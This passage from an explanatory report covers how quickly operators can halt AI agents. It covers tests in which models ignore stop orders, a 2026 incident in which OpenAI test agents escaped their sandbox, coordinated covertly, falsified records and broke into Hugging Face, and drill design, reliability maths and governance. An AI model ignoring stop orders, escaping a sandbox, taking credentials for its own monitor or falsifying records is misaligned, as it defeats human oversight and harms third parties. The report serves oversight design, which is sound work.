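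The wording of the order also mattered, but no version was the worst in every setting. In the real sessions, Qwen failed to comply with a plain request to stop in 18% of tests, while Kimi failed most often, in 7% of tests, when the order cited a production emergency. The effect of timing was also inconsistent. Failures became more common towards the end of the software repairs, where models more often claimed to be nearly finished, but were most common around the middle of the command-line tasks. An operator that tests only one message at one point in a task could easily miss the conditions under which a model fails to stop.

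In most failures in the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model issued its next command without saying it refused to stop. With no signature check, 77% of failures were of this kind, so a monitor that looks for stated refusals would miss most of them.

These tests probably understate the rates in some respects. The harness blocked every command, so the tests did not check whether a model that agreed to stop would stay stopped. Models had no chance to prevent the order from being sent, and all the tasks involved software. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, rated the benchmark transcripts as very likely to be tests but scored the real sessions about the same as ordinary use.

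### Designing a stop for an agent that may not obey

Low failure rates add up across many agents. Suppose the shop sends a stop order to ten refund agents, and each has a 1% chance of ignoring it. If the failures are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one agent carries on, which is enough to lose $50 a second. At 3.6%, the overall rate in the command-line tasks, the chance is 31%.

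The stop should therefore work even if the agent ignores it, as the shop's block on payments does. The dispute over motives then matters much less to the operator, because the block works equally well whether the agent is confused, stubborn or doubts that the order is genuine. This kind of stop also deals with fake orders, because the real stop no longer passes through the text the agent reads.

A message to the agent can still be useful once the block is in place. A cooperative agent can list the refunds it had begun, which saves staff some searching, but they should check the list against the payment records. The message should be signed and state plainly what the agent must do and that stopping takes priority over the task.

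Cooperation still matters when choosing a model, because a block outside the agent may have gaps, such as a tool that someone forgot to connect to the block. The shop should test how a new model responds to stop orders during the shop's own refund work, varying the wording and timing of the orders. A good result is a reason to prefer that model, but the shop should still keep the block.

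## How long it took to notice and stop agents in 2026

The time to halt an agent runs from its first harmful action to its last, and consists of detecting the problem, deciding to stop the agent and carrying out that decision. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, detection and decision took so long that Hugging Face locked the agents out six days before OpenAI began to shut down the tests behind the attack.

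OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what they could do. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found a way onto the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

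### Warnings before the break-in

The UTC timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident contains three warnings from before the break-in. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the unauthorised channel and found cases of forbidden internet access, but training continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for a new, highly persistent model to 11 June. That model later did most of the hacking.

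The second warning was an alert on 27 June, about a day after agents gained administrator access to an internal server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and crashed it. Responders investigated the crash the next day, found that agents had administrator-level control, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The crash led responders to stop the agents eight days after the alert.

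The stop did not last long. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running at 01:16 on 6 July and resumed its tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the leaders of its incident response did not yet know that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Stopping the run on 27 June would not have been enough to prevent the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched on or after 7 July. OpenAI would also have had to keep the tests closed until it understood what the agents were doing.

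After the incident, OpenAI's researchers reviewed records of the model's training runs and found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one run. The records existed at the time, but nobody had searched them for this behaviour.

### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and ran their own commands there at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The number of attackers also grew quickly. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part when one of them confirmed that the first method worked, and the share then rose above 90%. The attack would have been much smaller if someone had stopped it on Saturday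 morning rather than Saturday night.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, including their preparations elsewhere. The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour, so each day of delay allowed nearly 4,000 more.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says it did so "earlier this week" with the help of an AI model that separates security signals from routine noise. The disclosure doesn't give the time, but the company must have noticed by Monday 13 July, when it cut off the agents' access. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weak.

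Partial stops failed because the attacker rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The lockout on 13 July held, after Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected servers, and contacted the cloud company Modal to close off a customer's rented server that the agents had been using to launch their attack. The remaining agents found their credentials rejected. One mistook the error for an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered, so it might have resumed if access had returned.

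Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, and by early that morning all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators were gone. The investigators could not establish why. They think an outside process probably killed the agents, since none had discussed running out of budget at that time. The largest reduction in the attack may therefore have been accidental.

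### Why the victim disclosed first

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it had anything to disclose. The attack on Hugging Face's systems set off alarms there. OpenAI's evidence was in the reasoning and tool calls of test runs, but the company had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research tests.

Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not who was responsible or which model the system used. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker blocked the work. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own servers. They finished in hours what they said would usually take days, and now advise other companies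 to have such a model ready before an incident.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI might have discovered its own connection to the intrusion that day if it had searched its logs for traffic to Hugging Face. It did not make the connection until 20 July, while investigating an attack on its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

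Each company had held part of the answer, a discovery Willison calls his favourite detail of the timeline. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covers OpenAI's public admission on 21 July. The admission came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### From alert to stop on 19 July

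On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity by agents inside the company's own research systems. The alert led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI says the flagged activity was separate from the events that led to the break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

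The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. The agents did much of that day's damage in between:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring software raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine underneath their container |
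| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring software that had raised the alert. An agent with those credentials might have been able to interfere with the tool monitoring it, creating a risk of common-cause failure. OpenAI does not report that any agent interfered with the tool.

Part of the delay may have occurred because it was a Sunday and 12:03 UTC is just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alert of 27 June and the server failure that staff investigated on 5 July also fell on weekends, so operators whose agents run all week need staff who can stop them on weekends too.

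Once OpenAI decided to act, it stopped the tests fairly quickly but took much longer to find everything connected with them. Responders deleted the agent's new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, about eight hours after it was created. Early that day, they also removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By the end of the day, nobody at OpenAI could launch the test.

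Shutting down the models took longer still. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Staff found and shut down one more version from the family on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI is now building software to find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task.

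### OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring

OpenAI says the monitoring of written reasoning it has since introduced would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

A monitor would probably have found something, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reacted to the unauthorised channel with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Wijk and colleagues found that agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions, but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on some runs from the incident, the automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

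The timing is also plausible. The first data left Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so a page more than a day earlier would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. The agents did not post the Hugging Face credentials they had found until 09:41 that morning, so the monitor would have had to react to something earlier, such as the agents' internet access or their message board, both of which had restarted on 8 July. OpenAI does not specify which activity it means. If it counts the breach from the first command at 16:07 on 11 July, the discovery of the credentials could also have triggered the page early enough.

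A day would have been ample time for staff who followed the 30-minute rule. But an alert does not guarantee that staff will stop a run. On 27 June, they received one, understood roughly what was happening and let the run continue. The new rule makes a pause the default, which in a case like that probably matters more than the monitor.

OpenAI is also judging the monitor with hindsight. It says its reviews have become better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and that improvement may have helped the monitor. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for the period. The tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents, so even a low rate could have produced enough false alarms to distract staff from the real one.

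Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and they did not see the company's report before publication. It is reasonable to believe that the new system would have raised an alert. It is much less certain that staff would have paused every test in time, rather than only the run that triggered the alert.

### The delays compared

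Delays in other cases from 2026 were much shorter or longer. In March, an agent at Meta exposed data for two hours. OpenAI learned in August of a June incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government in September.

| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Agent exposes data, March | Exposure ends | 2 hours |
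| Medicare portal | Incident, June | OpenAI learns of it, August | 1 to 3 months |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI learns of it, August | OpenAI tells the government, September | Up to 2 months |
| OpenAI's package server | Agents gain administrator access, 26 June | OpenAI takes the server offline, 5 July | About 9 days |
| Rented server at Modal | Agents first run commands on it, 9 July | Hugging Face contacts Modal to lock them out, 13 July | About 4 days |
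| Hugging Face | Agents first extract data, 11 July | Hugging Face locks them out, 13 July | About 2.5 days |
| Hugging Face | Agents first extract data, 11 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's own systems | Alert, 12:03 on 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | OpenAI shuts down one more model version, 29 July | 10 days |

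Delays cannot be calculated for two further cases, Anthropic's July disclosure about three organisations and OpenAI's training-run incident of 20 September, because each has only one date.

Whether detection or the decision to stop took longer at OpenAI depends on the starting date. Counted from 8 July, when the agents returned to the internet, detection took almost eleven and a half days and the decision five and a half hours, so detection accounts for 98% of the time. But OpenAI's responders had known since 27 June that agents were misusing the package server. Counted from the administrator access of 26 June, detection took about a day. OpenAI then took another 22 days to decide to shut down the tests, which paused only briefly after the server failed.

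The second count is more useful to an operator. The first suggests buying a better monitor, but the responders had most of the relevant facts and still judged that the run could continue. The second count therefore suggests deciding in advance which findings require a stop. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since its plans include set triggers for escalating a problem and clearer rules on who can pause or end the work.

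Carrying out a stop was the shortest stage wherever one organisation controlled everything the agents needed. Taking the package server offline ended the agents' use of it the same day, and Hugging Face's full lockout worked after its partial ones had failed. Stopping agents was slow where nobody had a complete list of what to stop, as with the versions of OpenAI's model.

In the Medicare case, the time to halt doesn't include the delay before anyone told the affected organisation. Until it is told, an organisation can't check its records, replace passwords or warn the people whose data it holds. The two hours at Meta were short by comparison, but anyone who copied the exposed data in that time still has it.

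### How far the evidence can be trusted

Most of this history comes from companies' accounts of their own actions. Only OpenAI's account covers its decision to let the 27 June run continue and the five and a half hours on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues' investigation officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records they reviewed came from 7 July or later.

Even within that period, the investigators' evidence on timing has limits. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed these and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say it made errors and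 may have been too charitable to the agents, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the work, and they say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their judgement calls in drafting were affected by concern that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, so that the public would learn less about the next incident. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

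METR has called for broader investigations that would also trace the causes of such behaviour in a model's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices.

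The published cases are also unrepresentative. A company that stops an agent after thirty seconds has little reason to announce it, so the delays in the table are probably longer than those in most incidents that operators catch. But the table also leaves out any incidents that nobody has noticed. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare case for at least a month, and the break-in at Hugging Face might never have been traced to OpenAI's agents if they had not also attacked OpenAI.

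## Testing a stop control before it is needed

OpenAI learned during a real attack how long its stops took. An operator can measure its own time to halt earlier and with much less at risk, but few seem to do so. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, reports in its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down its AI systems. 56% did not know how long a halt would take in a security incident, and 32% believed they could manage it within an hour. The 32% figure may be too high because the poll recorded beliefs, not measured times.

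### Listing how the halt could go wrong

A drill can test only the failures somebody has thought of, so the shop should first list the ways its halt could fail. One method for doing this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers developed for aircraft and other safety-critical systems. The analyst names the losses to prevent, maps who or what gives commands to whom, asks how each command could cause a loss, and then looks for what could make that happen. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lists four ways a command can go wrong: it is not given when needed, it is given when it would do harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.

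These questions reveal failures that happen without any part breaking. For example, OpenAI's alert of 27 June worked, but nobody gave the command to stop.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to systems that contain AI. Applied to the command "halt the refund agent", the four questions might produce this list:

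| Fault in the command | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| It never comes | The supervisor sees the alert but does nothing, because the website depends on the agent |
| It comes when it does harm | A holiday rush reaches the cap, and the halt leaves genuine customers unpaid |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The supervisor waits for a manager, or an engineer ends the agent's process before disabling the program that restarts it |
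| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A nightly reset lifts the block on payments before anyone has repaired the agent, or the block stays on for days after a false alarm |

Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult, because an AI system can act much faster than the people controlling it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a command to kill a coding agent can come too late. One cause is a slow decision procedure that delays the command after the person in charge has correctly seen the need to stop. Another is a warning that sits unread in a queue. Each cause needs a different fix, so the team running the agent should record both.

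Each entry should state the circumstances. "The halt comes too late" is too vague to test, whereas "The supervisor halts the agent more than two minutes after refunds reach 60 a minute" gives the shop a condition to create and a time to measure. The shop should keep an entry even if another safeguard would catch the problem, because the handbook treats STPA as a worst-case method, and in the worst case the other safeguard also fails.

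The list will still be incomplete. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that STPA finds every hazard, and they left systems with several agents for later work. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists from the same material, so two people at the shop could each make a list and compare them.

### Running the drills

The shop should first run an announced rehearsal of its shutdown procedure on a copy of the payment system. Once that works, it can rehearse on the live system. The drill leader could have the payment software send 60 small refunds a minute to accounts the shop owns. The time to halt is the interval between the first of these refunds and the last one to arrive. The shop should measure it at the receiving accounts, because a dashboard may show a stop while payments continue.

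Staff who expect a drill will be watching the screen, so most drills should be unannounced. Only the drill leader and the payment company, which might otherwise suspect fraud, need to know the date. Some drills should take place on the busiest days, when many refunds are under way and the supervisor has other work.

In other drills, the leader disables one safeguard. For example, the leader might switch off the cap to test whether the supervisor notices the fault, or freeze the refund counter to test whether anyone notices that it doesn't match the bank's records. A temporary limit at the payment company can protect real money during the drill. *Testing of safety systems*, an article in the trade magazine Operations Engineer, warns that testers must return any bypass to normal afterwards. At the shop, a second person should check that the cap is on again.

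Several of OpenAI's warnings fell on weekends. A drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday tests things that an office-hours drill cannot, such as whether the supervisor's phone wakes them and whether they can log in from home.

Stopping ten agents at once tests whether the shop has a complete list of them. Staff should also note what else stopped, because Lu warns that a shutdown may interrupt unrelated work when task records are incomplete.

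The shop can test one part of the halt without affecting live payments by inserting stop orders into recorded runs, as Biyani and colleagues did. This measures whether the model complies with the order, but not how long the halt takes.

### Why the slowest stops matter most

Suppose the shop disables the cap and runs 20 drills in which a supervisor has to halt the agent. At $3,000 a minute, a real fault would have cost this much:

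| Time to halt | Number of drills | Loss per drill | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 16 | $6,000 | $96,000 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| 90 minutes | 1 | $270,000 | $270,000 |

The typical drill takes two minutes and costs $6,000, but the average loss is $22,800 because the slowest drill accounts for 59% of the total. That result should stay in the record even if the supervisor's phone was switched off that night, because phones will be off during real faults too. If the leader has to end a drill after two hours, the record should show "more than two hours".

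The shop should therefore keep the time from every drill and divide it into detection, decision and execution. In the 90-minute drill, nearly all the delay came before anyone made a decision, so faster software would have saved almost no time, but a second person on call would have helped.

Twenty drills also have about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of missing the slowest 5% of stops entirely. The shop would need 59 drills to bring that chance below 5%. It can collect some extra times without running more drills by recording how quickly the agent stops and how long a restart takes at every false halt.

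### How much a run of successes proves

A halt can also fail completely. If it fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 1%, 300 drills would all succeed only 4.9% of the time. If the shop runs 300 drills without a failure, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Smaller claims need fewer drills:

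| Drills, all successful | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one drill fails, the shop needs about 473 in total to support the 1% claim.

At one drill a week, 300 drills take almost six years. Software can test the technical part every night, but not whether a supervisor would wake up. Each test blocks payments in a copy of the system and then attempts a refund, which produces 300 results in ten months.

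The figure also holds only for conditions like those in the drills. Three hundred weekday stops of a single agent are weak evidence that the control would stop ten agents on a Sunday night. Running 300 tests in one afternoon, with the same staff and software, also provides less evidence than 300 independent tests would, because the results are far from independent.

### When two safeguards fail together

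If the shop's cap and its supervisor each fail once in 100 faults, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. Engineers often adjust this figure with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of failures that have a common cause. If *q* is the chance that one safeguard fails, then

chance that both fail = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. If a tenth of failures have a common cause, a double failure is almost eleven times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

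Adding a third safeguard that reads the same refund counter hardly helps the shop, because the same fault can disable all three. The chance that all three fail is still about 1 in 1,000. Keeping two safeguards but separating them enough to reduce β to 2% lowers the chance that both fail to about 1 in 3,400.

A tenth is a realistic share, and perhaps a low one. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values of β between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. At 20%, the shop's two safeguards fail together about once in 480. The figures varied widely between installations, and results for valves and gas detectors may not apply to software. β could easily be higher for software, because identical copies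 of a program share every bug.

People can also create common causes of failure. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards may weaken together over months. Staff grant more exceptions to permissions, remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and add no reviewers as the work grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them come from the same pressure to work faster.

Drills cannot confirm a double-failure rate like one in 10,000, because that would take about 30,000 drills without a double failure. Instead, the shop can switch off one shared component at a time, such as the login service or the refund counter, and see which safeguards stop working.

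### Proof testing in industry

Chemical plants have long had to rely on equipment that they hardly ever use. A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and a fault that prevents it from closing stays hidden until someone tests the valve or needs it. Plants therefore carry out proof tests, periodic tests meant to reveal hidden faults. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives formulas for the effect of these tests. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses a simple version:

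average chance of failure when needed = rate of hidden faults × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault arises, on average, halfway between tests. Suppose the shop's emergency stop breaks unnoticed about once a year, perhaps because a key expires or someone renames a server. With monthly tests, it would fail about one time in 24 when needed. Weekly tests reduce that to one in 104, roughly the figure in the calculation for two safeguards, and daily tests to one in 730. HSE restricts the formula to equipment needed no more than once a year, so it suits an emergency stop better than a cap that triggers every busy day.

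*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (61508 Association, 2024) applies the same halved test interval to common-cause failures in paired equipment. More frequent tests therefore also shorten the time a shared fault stays hidden.

The formula assumes that a test finds every hidden fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons why real tests miss some. Some tests would destroy the component, some cannot be done while the plant is running, and others would endanger workers. If the shop's weekly test can find only 80% of hidden faults, and the rest are found only in a full drill once a year, the stop fails about one time in nine. Nearly all of those failures come from faults that the weekly test cannot find.

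### Why agents are harder to test than valves

An agent that passes a stop test in March may have a new model, new tools and a new refund policy by April, whereas a valve would still be the same valve. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one. The 300 successful drills were then run on a version of the agent that is no longer in use.

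A change of model invalidates tests of the monitor but not the nightly tests of the block on payments, because the block works separately from the model.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model behaves well during evaluation and pursues other aims when it is less likely to be caught, but they give no measurements of how often this happens. Even so, a drill that depends on the model's cooperation is weaker evidence than one that cuts off its access. Using ordinary customer requests and varying the timing makes a drill harder to recognise, though the shop can never be certain that the model has not recognised it.

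Realistic drills can cause harm. A ten-minute halt on an ordinary day delays about 60 genuine refunds, and a badly timed hard stop of the server agent could damage the database it is moving. Staff may also mistake a real fault for a drill and respond slowly, so the drill leader needs an agreed phrase that means "this is real". The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, so a drill also needs its own spending limit, a fixed end time and a separate way to stop it.

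### Signs that a control exists only on paper

Controls tend to weaken while nothing goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson's work, describe organisations that grow complacent after a quiet period and controllers whose understanding of a system is outdated. They recommend regular audits to find such weaknesses before an event exposes them.

ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* distinguishes having a written control from being able to carry it out under time pressure. Often what is missing is permission. Among the 1,213 recorded incidents that Perez studied, he found 632 in which a stop was possible but absent. The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of these and technology in 126. An auditor should therefore question the night shift as well as inspect the software. Any of these findings suggests that the control would not work when needed:

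- The person on duty does not know who may halt the agent, or has to wake a manager for permission.
- The limit appears on a dashboard but is not connected to anything that can block a payment.
- Staff cannot produce a current list of the agent's keys, scheduled jobs and helper agents.
- The stop button uses the same servers or login as the agent.
- All the drills took place in office hours, with notice.
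- The latest drill predates the current model or tools.
- The operator quotes an average time to halt but has no record of the slowest one.
- Staff counted a drill as a success because the screen showed "stopped", without checking the bank's records.
- Someone switched off a safeguard for a test or a busy day, and nothing shows that anyone switched it back on.
- A drill failed, and nobody repeated it after the repair.

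## Who can order a stop: coalitions, companies and governments

The shop can halt its refund agent at any time, but an outsider harmed by an agent usually has no such power. In July 2026 Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out of its own systems but could not shut the agents down. Coalitions such as the Partnership on AI can recommend that companies build stop controls, and companies can promise to use them. Only a government can force a company to stop a system, as the US government did in June 2026.

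### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, according to its *Progress Through Partnership*. It now has more than 150 partners, including universities, broadcasters and campaign groups such as the ACLU. The partner list in its 2025 annual report includes OpenAI, Apple and Meta but not Anthropic or xAI. According to the same report (Partnership on AI, 2026), 53% of the Partnership's revenue comes from companies and 47% from philanthropy.

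Several rules limit the influence companies gain by funding the Partnership on AI. Its *Transparency and Governance* explains that companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats, that the main corporate donations cannot be tied to a particular project, and that directors do not decide what a project concludes. However, the board approves the overall research strategy and every new partner, and each company that joins makes a yearly contribution.

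The Partnership on AI (PAI) can recommend practices to its partners but cannot compel them to adopt any. It gathered comments from more than 100 stakeholders for *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, its guidance on AI-generated images, audio and video, and planned to review the document every year. It compares the document to a constitution rather than a set of laws, and says it will not audit or certify anyone.

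In September 2025, the Partnership on AI released the framework for deciding which agents need real-time monitoring and two publications on agent governance. Its report on gaps in agent records followed in 2026. The Partnership's *Agents of Change* says a grant from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology provided seed funding for the monitoring work.

### Do members follow the guidance?

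The Partnership's own history lists a few cases of companies using its guidance. In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the recommendations on hiring the workers who label training data, and Meta cited the Partnership's advice on publishing research when it released a language model. The history lists no company that has adopted the guidance on agents.

There is more evidence about synthetic media, because the Partnership on AI made reporting a condition of signing up. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, an interviewee from the Partnership says it required all 18 signatories to write a case study on how they had applied the guidance. The Partnership's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) draws lessons from these case studies but calls them a limited sample, and they are also the companies' accounts of their own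 conduct.

The best check so far is the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed more than 150 public documents to see how well 13 developers shared information about their models' effects. It rated the leading companies' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate and the others' as limited. The public still does not know how common serious incidents are. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) names the 13 developers, only seven of which are on the Partnership's partner list. The ratings don't compare partners with non-partners, so they can't show whether joining makes a difference.

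Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the Partnership on AI, seems to agree that evidence is missing. When the Partnership announced a record of what organisations have done, she said the responsible AI field has principles but lacks "proof" (Partnership on AI, 2026). The record will open to the public in spring 2027, and a yearly report will assess whether the actions in it have had any effect.

### Is an industry-funded coalition worth having?

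The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership in 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, the group said that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes. It also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, and accepted that the Partnership's publications could not match that position. So part of the disagreement was about aims, and more independent funding might not have resolved it.

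The case for such a coalition is that the companies know more than most outsiders about how agents fail and will have to build the controls. Staff from OpenAI and Microsoft worked with academics on the framework for monitoring agents. Conversations between partners also inspired a separate coalition that sets standards for recording where an image came from.

The funding is a good reason to ask what the guidance leaves out. Advice to monitor agents suits companies that sell them better than advice to withhold them would, although that doesn't make it bad advice. The lack of enforcement power is a bigger limitation, because a partner can help write and publicly endorse a recommendation on stopping agents without changing its own practices.

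### Promises to pause

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own level. Most signatories published a safety policy by the next summit in February 2025 or soon afterwards.

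In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed that pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this condition is that a careful company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one overtake it. But the policy no longer calls for a pause when the race is close, which is when companies have the strongest motive to cut corners.

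Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work later that year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the September pause.

| Company | What it paused | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
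| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August; several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Announced by 25 September, after an incident on 20 September |

OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

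These pauses show better than any pledge that companies will sometimes stop voluntarily. They also show the limits of relying on voluntary pauses. The pauses in the table came only after incidents, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives nobody outside the companies the power to order a stop.

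### Who may stop work inside a company

In an emergency, whoever is on call usually decides whether to order a stop, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Senior managers normally decide whether to suspend a training run or cancel a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could also delay a release.

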